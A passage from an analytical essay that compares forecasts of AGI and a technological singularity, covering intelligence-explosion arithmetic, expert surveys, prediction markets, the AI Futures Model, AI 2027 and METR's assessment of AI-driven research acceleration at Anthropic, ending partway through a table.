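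If AI systems do all the research, each doubling of quality also doubles the research workforce. Dividing by 2 gives the time for each doubling compared with the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 times | The same | 0.71 times |
| First five doublings, in months | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 |
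| Months until software is 32 times better | 59 | 30 | 17 |
| Months until it is 1,024 times better | 321 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Months until it is infinitely good | Never | Never | 20.5 |

When r is below 1, progress fizzles out, though a 32-fold improvement in five years would still be remarkable. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. An r of 2 corresponds to φ = 1.5 in Sandberg's equation.

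The last row is idealised. With r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, during which AI systems would have to think of an improvement, test it and put it into use. Training a leading model can take months. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, so training time would delay an explosion without preventing it. But there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit.

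An explosion with a limit can still be large. Suppose r is 2 for the first ten doublings and then drops to 0.7. Software becomes 1,024 times better in 20 months, and the tenth doubling takes eight days. The next takes 11 days, the one after that 15, and progress keeps slowing. Progress never becomes infinitely fast, but that would probably not matter to people living through those 20 months.

Forethought tries to estimate r from the history of computing. For image recognition, its central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, and for programs that solve certain logic problems it is 3.5. Forethought's overall guess for AI is between 1 and 4. But researchers had more and more computing power throughout the period these figures cover, and may have needed it for their experiments. To allow for a fixed supply of chips, Forethought lowers the range to between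 0.5 and 2, which is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, and describes both the data and the models used so far as flawed.

This version of the singularity has a fairly clear test. Someone would have to show that AI systems were doing the research and that each doubling of software quality was taking less time than the last, without added chips or human staff to explain the speedup. Faster progress at a company that had just doubled its computing power would not be enough.

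### A singularity that has already begun

AISafety.info, an introductory website, says that AI alignment researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much, partly because people have used it so inconsistently. But the heads of AI companies have taken it up again, and Fortune (2026) reports that comments by Sam Altman and Elon Musk in July brought it new attention.

Altman (2025) begins *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He concedes that daily life looks much the same, that people still die of disease, and that robots do not yet walk the streets. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that gradual changes will add up to something big over a few decades (quoted in TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*).

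The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from which nothing can return. The singularity lies further in, and a traveller who crosses the horizon of a very large black hole notices nothing unusual at first. Taken literally, Altman's metaphor means that people can no longer turn back, not that they have reached the singularity. Vinge's comparison was instead about being unable to see what comes next. His singularity would make prediction very difficult, but Altman goes on to make several predictions about AI and robots.

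Almost any steady progress would fit Altman's description, so it is hard to think of an observation that would prove him wrong. Exponential growth has no point where it takes off. From anywhere on the curve, the past looks flat and the future looks steep, and this would have been as true in 1975 as in 2025. A singularity that consists of smooth exponential progress therefore has no date, and a prediction that it will arrive "in ten to fifteen years" cannot be right or wrong. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, instead attacks the essay's assurance that things will turn out well.

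Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as AI drastically speeding up science and technology as a whole, until people struggle to keep up. He believes 2026 has produced convincing evidence that it "has now begun".

Clark's first piece of evidence is that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He also cites AI systems' work on famous mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, where in many cases they supplied the central insight. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, and AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves. Clark stresses that much of this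 comes from the same few general-purpose models, so he expects progress in one field to spread to others.

These examples are good evidence that AI can contribute to research at the highest level, but Clark's definition is about the speed of science as a whole. More code does not necessarily mean faster research, and a few great results in mathematics do not show how fast medicine or materials science is moving. Clark himself expects most of the general acceleration in "the coming years". His evidence therefore better supports a prediction that the singularity is starting than a claim that it has started.

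In the lecture, Clark points out that for about half a century, countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has produced less. If AI is speeding up science, that trend should reverse. Effective new drugs, better batteries and higher crop yields should arrive faster in many fields at once, and keep doing so after the first easy gains. Economists could test for this using existing records, although a drug that AI helped to discover in 2026 might not finish its clinical trials until the 2030s.

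If Clark turns out to be right, there was never a wait of ten to fifteen years. Claim 3 would then be about the past, and the evidence for or against it would be how much people had let AI systems do without approval by 2026.

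## The dates that surveys, panels and individuals give

Clark thinks the singularity began in 2026. Others expect it decades from now. Many forecasters avoid the word and give a date for another milestone, such as AI that can do every job.

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey in the table below. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives that survey's most striking result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people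 with excellent records of predicting world events. The table also takes figures from Metaculus and from Sarma and colleagues, who summarise what some leaders of AI companies were saying in early 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Year or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than any human's | Probably between 2005 and 2030 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 and 2024 | AI as capable as a human | 2029 |
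| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 and 2024 | Singularity, as a merger of humans and AI | 2045 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, according to Todd | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 |
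| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as AI that beats most professionals at desk work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "General" AI, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
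| Some company leaders, according to Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | Within one to four years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | By 2028 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October 2026 | Singularity, as AI drastically speeding up science | Already begun |

Kurzweil has kept the same two dates for about twenty years, while most other people have changed theirs. His 2029 date once seemed very early, but some company leaders now expect AGI before then.

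### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey forecast when two milestones would be reached. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The median forecasts for the two are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks.

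Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so the two groups should have had similar views. The gap between their answers was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. One possibility is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all jobs, people gave dates for truck drivers, shop salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to go. People who have just thought about particular jobs, such as delivering babies, will probably choose a later date than people thinking about "tasks" in general. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

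The form of the question mattered too. AI Impacts asked half the researchers for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a particular year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

| Milestone | When asked for a year | When asked for a chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% after 20 years | 30% after 20 years, 50% after 40 years |
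| Every occupation | 50% after 70 years | 2% after 20 years, 10% after 50 years |

If researchers had settled views, the two columns would agree. For tasks, simply changing the form of the question doubled the wait.

Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them prevents people from quoting only the more exciting result, and he found that reports had mentioned the tasks result much more often. But averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which one the researchers believed.

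The researchers also disagreed widely. On the combined question, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% by 2048 and another quarter gave a chance above 60%. They were even more divided about occupations, with many thinking full automation by 2100 was nearly certain, many thinking it was nearly impossible, and fewer in between. The median of 2116 therefore falls between two groups, and few researchers in either would defend that date.

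Grace, who led the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that about 15% of the researchers they contacted in 2023 took part, and advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. The surveys are better evidence of how opinion changes, because the questions have stayed almost the same. The median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Most of that change came in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

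Neither milestone is a singularity, but the survey also asked what would follow once machines could do every task. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. A straight line between those answers reaches 50% after about 16 years, which added to 2047 gives 2063. This estimate is very crude, but it suggests that 2047 is too early to quote as these researchers' date for a singularity.

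### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers as well as superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than 90% of their colleagues, judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
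- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this did happen, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

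These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the date that most people would quote.

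These figures are approximate because the median of several products is not usually the product of the medians. Suppose there are only three experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039 if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 95% | 60% | 57% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 12.5%. With other answers, that median could be above 20%. An exact result would require multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

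The panel's experts give a median date of 2050 for AGI, which is surprisingly late compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. In the survey, machines have to beat people at every task, including physical ones such as surgery, and do it more cheaply. The panel's AGI needs no body, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a person, so it ought to arrive sooner. The panel had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. Its median would be later still if it allowed for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century.

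This may be partly because the panel has to agree that AGI exists. If a company built it in 2044 and the experts argued about it until 2050, the right answer would be 2050. The panel also includes more kinds of expert, and perhaps people outside AI research expect slower progress. Sarma and colleagues think differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. They note that people with similar training in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

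The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, with 8.5% for level 10.

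That question may be the closest the panel came to asking about a singularity within fifteen years. A change as large as the rise of humans would meet most of the definitions, and experts put the chance of one at about one in nine. If a change as large as farming also counts, they put the chance at 35%.

### A disputed question in the panel's first report

In 2025 the institute gave the panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-winning novels and independently develop cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario.

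Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One expert might answer "23%" without expecting rapid progress at all, because they are certain that progress would be ambiguous and that 23% of panelists would call it rapid. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would call it rapid, and otherwise expect none to.

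The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The 2026 AGI question does not have this fault, because it is directly about the chance that a majority will agree.

Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee. Anyone who expected less had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. That is a fair defence of the question, but someone who saw only the result could still think experts had ruled out slower progress.

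### Why the Metaculus date keeps moving

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four conditions that a single system must meet. One, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, is to pass a two-hour conversation in which the judges actively try to expose it as a machine. The median has moved a great deal:

| Date of forecast | Median | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
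|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 | June 2045 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | | |

A user named Anthony (2020) wrote an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which appears beside the October figures. In 2020, the median forecast for general AI was about fifty years away, according to 80,000 Hours.

The median moved about three years later during 2025, and by July 2026 most of that change had reversed. Other forecasters' dates shifted in much the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks named researchers who have published at least two dates for AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Only one of them moved to an earlier date over 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast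 moved it earlier.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes much of the second change to Claude Opus 4.5, a model that programmers found they could leave to work on substantial projects alone. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work, but two months later he described them as powerful alien tools.

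Forecasters should change their dates when they get new evidence, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. As FutureSearch points out, someone who expects to give an earlier date next month already has a reason to give it now. Large swings in both directions suggest that people were reacting too strongly to the latest model. The net change on Metaculus from February 2025 to July 2026 was only seven months.

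The date a forecast gives depends partly on who is asked. 80,000 Hours compares three groups that used the Metaculus definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, the Samotsvety group, whose superforecasters follow AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave 25% by 2029. The last two groups probably attracted people who already thought AI was important, and the first group answered before ChatGPT came out.

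### What company leaders say

Company leaders have more recent information than anyone else, because they see models before release, but they also have money to raise and products to sell. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders were saying in January 2025 that AGI would arrive in two to five years, which meant between 2027 and 2030. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues found some of them saying one to four years, which gives the same range. The leaders' dates therefore didn't move back over that year, although critics often joke that AGI is always the same number of years away.

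Altman gave a more specific date when he said OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to a TechCrunch headline of 29 October 2025. How early that is depends on what "legitimate" means. A system that can run experiments and write them up is much easier to build than one that invents important new methods. In Epoch's October 2026 test, AI could not yet invent such methods.

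AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Three of the five came from company leaders, and it marked all three as missed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman had predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. But the ledger deliberately picks the most publicized predictions, and five is a very small sample.

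Todd judges the leaders less harshly, as only slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and eighteen months would have done well. Amodei's prediction fits that range quite well if it applies only to his own company, where Claude was writing over 80% of new code by May 2026. If the leaders' AGI dates slipped by the same proportion, "one to four years" would become one to twelve years, or between 2027 and 2038. But a rule that worked for six-month predictions may not work for longer ones.

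Researchers at AI companies seem to expect faster change than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. The company researchers may have seen better evidence, or people who doubt that AGI is close may be less likely to take jobs building it. Both groups expected AI to change gradually from a tool or assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen next and when.

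### How recent forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047, but forecasters have made many short-term predictions about AI. Todd compares some of these with what happened over eighteen months. The next table adds two figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's own pages, including *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
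|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
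| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He might be expected to favour the optimists, since he had published a case for AGI by 2030 and is scoring his own forecasts too, but he is critical of his own errors. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

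The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were much further off. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives their 2023 estimate for a problem of this kind as 27 years, or about 2050. In the next survey, less than two years before the event, the estimate was slightly later, at about 2054. The panel did better, though on an easier question. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

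Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one in case the change didn't last. He also expected test scores to rise by equal steps, so that a score that had gone from 2% to 4% would gain another two points next. He now thinks the same amount of progress could take a score from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts of AI progress were close to the results or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's forecasts with actual results on tests related to AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the median forecast for 2025 was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Forecasters, including Todd, were also mostly right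 that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

The people in Epoch's survey also expected enormous changes over about fifteen years. The accuracy of their short-term forecasts provides only limited support for these longer ones. Suppose two people both predict next year's programming scores correctly. One expects AGI in 2030 because she thinks the same progress will spread to all desk work. The other expects it in 2055 because he thinks AI will take decades to learn work that computers can't grade, such as managing a difficult client. Their records are identical, so a reader can't tell from them who is right about AGI.

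Wiblin considers this gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. He also reports a rule of thumb from METR about tasks of the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company that replaced its staff with the model would still have a lot of work that nobody could do.

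A bad forecasting record can be more informative. Someone who expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem only in 2054 probably thought AI was much further from having original ideas than it was. If that belief also led them to a late date for AGI, they should now choose an earlier one. But if they chose a late date because they thought robots would be slow to learn surgery, the mathematical result should change their minds much less.

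The panel's AGI forecasts may already be out of date, since they came before OpenAI published AI solutions to a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems. Superforecasters, who had given the latest dates in Todd's comparison, were by then giving earlier dates than the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date, and their date for AGI was three years earlier.

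### Is ten to fifteen years early or late?

If the milestone is AGI as company leaders use the word, 2036 to 2041 is late. Most of their dates fall before 2031, and even with Todd's generous allowance for delay, they extend only to 2038. The range is also later than the Metaculus median of 2030 and Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence by 2030.

Ten to fifteen years is early by the panel's standards for AI that does desk work better than most professionals. A straight line between the experts' answers for 2039 and 2050 gives a chance of about 24% by the end of 2041. But Metaculus users and the panel's experts describe roughly similar abilities, and 2040 is halfway between their medians of 2030 and 2050. Ten to fifteen years is therefore a fairly typical forecast for AGI among people who follow the subject, and the recent record on cognitive work is a reason to prefer the earlier half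 of that range.

The same period is somewhat early for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. According to Adamczewski, the original AI Impacts analysis put the chance of such machines at 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047, which implies roughly 40% by the end of 2041. The period is early by 75 years or more for the automation of every occupation, but that date depends so heavily on the wording that it deserves little weight.

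A singularity is harder to date than AGI because hardly any survey asks about one by name. A forecast of "ten to fifteen years" puts it a few years before Kurzweil's 2045 and more than twenty years before the 2063 implied by the AI Impacts answers. The panel's experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans. On this evidence, "ten to fifteen years" is an ordinary forecast for AGI but an early one for a singularity. People who give the same date for both are assuming that AGI would quickly lead to a singularity.

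## Forecasts based on AI speeding up AI research

How soon a singularity would follow AGI depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project has tried to calculate this with a computer model. In November 2026, the project concluded that AI will probably be able to do AI research without human researchers at some point in 2027. It reached this conclusion mainly because of METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but others draw very different conclusions from that assessment.

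### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress at a leading AI company. Its main inputs are the company's human staff and the computing power it uses to train new models and run experiments. It combines hardware and software into one quantity, "effective compute". If a company trains a model on twice as much hardware, and better algorithms get three times as much out of that hardware, effective compute rises sixfold.

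As effective compute grows, the simulated AI passes three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would prefer this AI, on its own, to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

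The original model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons until they are long enough for AI to plausibly take over all the coding. It then allows for possible shortages of chips, money or electricity, which would slow progress, and for AI possibly speeding up the research. It also allows for the possibility that horizons may grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon.

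Getting from an Automated Coder to a SAR requires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Suppose a team has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and five of those experiments lead to improvements. An Automated Coder can write the code for each experiment in minutes, but the chips can still run only 100. If better taste raises the number of experiments that lead to improvements from five to ten, the team makes twice the progress with the same chips.

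Once a SAR exists, AI has taken over the whole research process. Better AI has better research taste, so it gets more from each experiment, and the results help produce AI with even better taste. But new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to make up for this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, much as software improves explosively when *r* is above 1. In the December 2025 version, with median settings, taste alone was not enough, and each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings became shorter in 38% of simulations. More chips and better coding can also keep progress going when improvements in taste are too slow.

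The group runs the simulation many times with different settings, because nobody knows the right ones. Some settings come from data, and they describe the rest as "intuitive guesses". They also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three years.

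### How the authors' dates have moved

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario in which a company automates its coding and then reaches superintelligence, all in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

In December 2025 they replaced the model behind the scenario. With Lifland's median settings, the old model had given January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", an earlier version of the coding milestone. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project traces the five years to four changes:

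| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years later |
| New estimates for settings, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year later |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year later |

The old model left out diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of research, software in the model would improve twice as fast forever, no matter how hard new ideas became to find. A programming error also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before full automation. So most of the delay came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

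The dates then moved earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change, described in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came mainly from new models' time horizons. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo shortened their estimates of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 and 4 months, respectively. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

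In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on "uplift", the number of times faster that AI makes the company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one, which is the extra speed due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. If present uplift is U, the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of A, and the doubling time is D, the wait is

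D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure, though. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study published in February found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, and a starting value of 1.2 would put the date in May 2029. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in a study that would sometimes bar them from using it.

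By August the authors had three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue, that gave similar dates, but they were still very uncertain. Lifland put the chance at 10% by June 2027 and 90% by October 2070.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is specific enough to check easily. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They later revised this estimate to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%.

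AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Most of the scenario's written descriptions were also accurate, including its description of coding agents that take instructions and make substantial changes on their own.

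The authors graded their own predictions. They got 65% by averaging by category, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. Their original graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as the curve they had meant to draw.

At 65% of the predicted speed, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is still well before 2036. But the 2025 predictions were mostly about test scores, money and programming, so their accuracy doesn't show whether automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year.

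### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest change in the group's dates followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let METR use its models for free.

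METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

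METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of it, "perhaps" about 80%, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life" from AI on the most important parts of model training, but AI could not yet make major contributions there entirely by itself.

The estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. Different reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic's models also now get nearly full marks on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong,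 dprkay (2026) argues that the scores also fit a one-off jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Such a jump, for instance from training a much larger model, need not happen again the next year.

All of this concerns well-specified tasks, where the result can be checked by a computer or against an answer key. METR was uncertain how far the finding applies to messier work.

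Readers cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and said this material could help other companies speed up their own AI. The missing evidence includes estimates of improvements in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making its models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work.

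Anthropic was more cautious in public. In its August risk report, it acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a private version of the same report called it plausible that the company was above that factor overall, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold speed-up from AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

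### From twice as fast to SAR in 2027

Five days after the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This matches 2^0.8, or 1.74. The calculation treats the causes of a speed-up as factors that multiply. AI contributes 1.74 and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15, which multiply to 2.

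Applying the same calculation to METR's other figures shows how uncertain the 1.7 is:

| Total speed-up | AI's part, if AI explains 50% | AI's part, if AI explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 times | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 |

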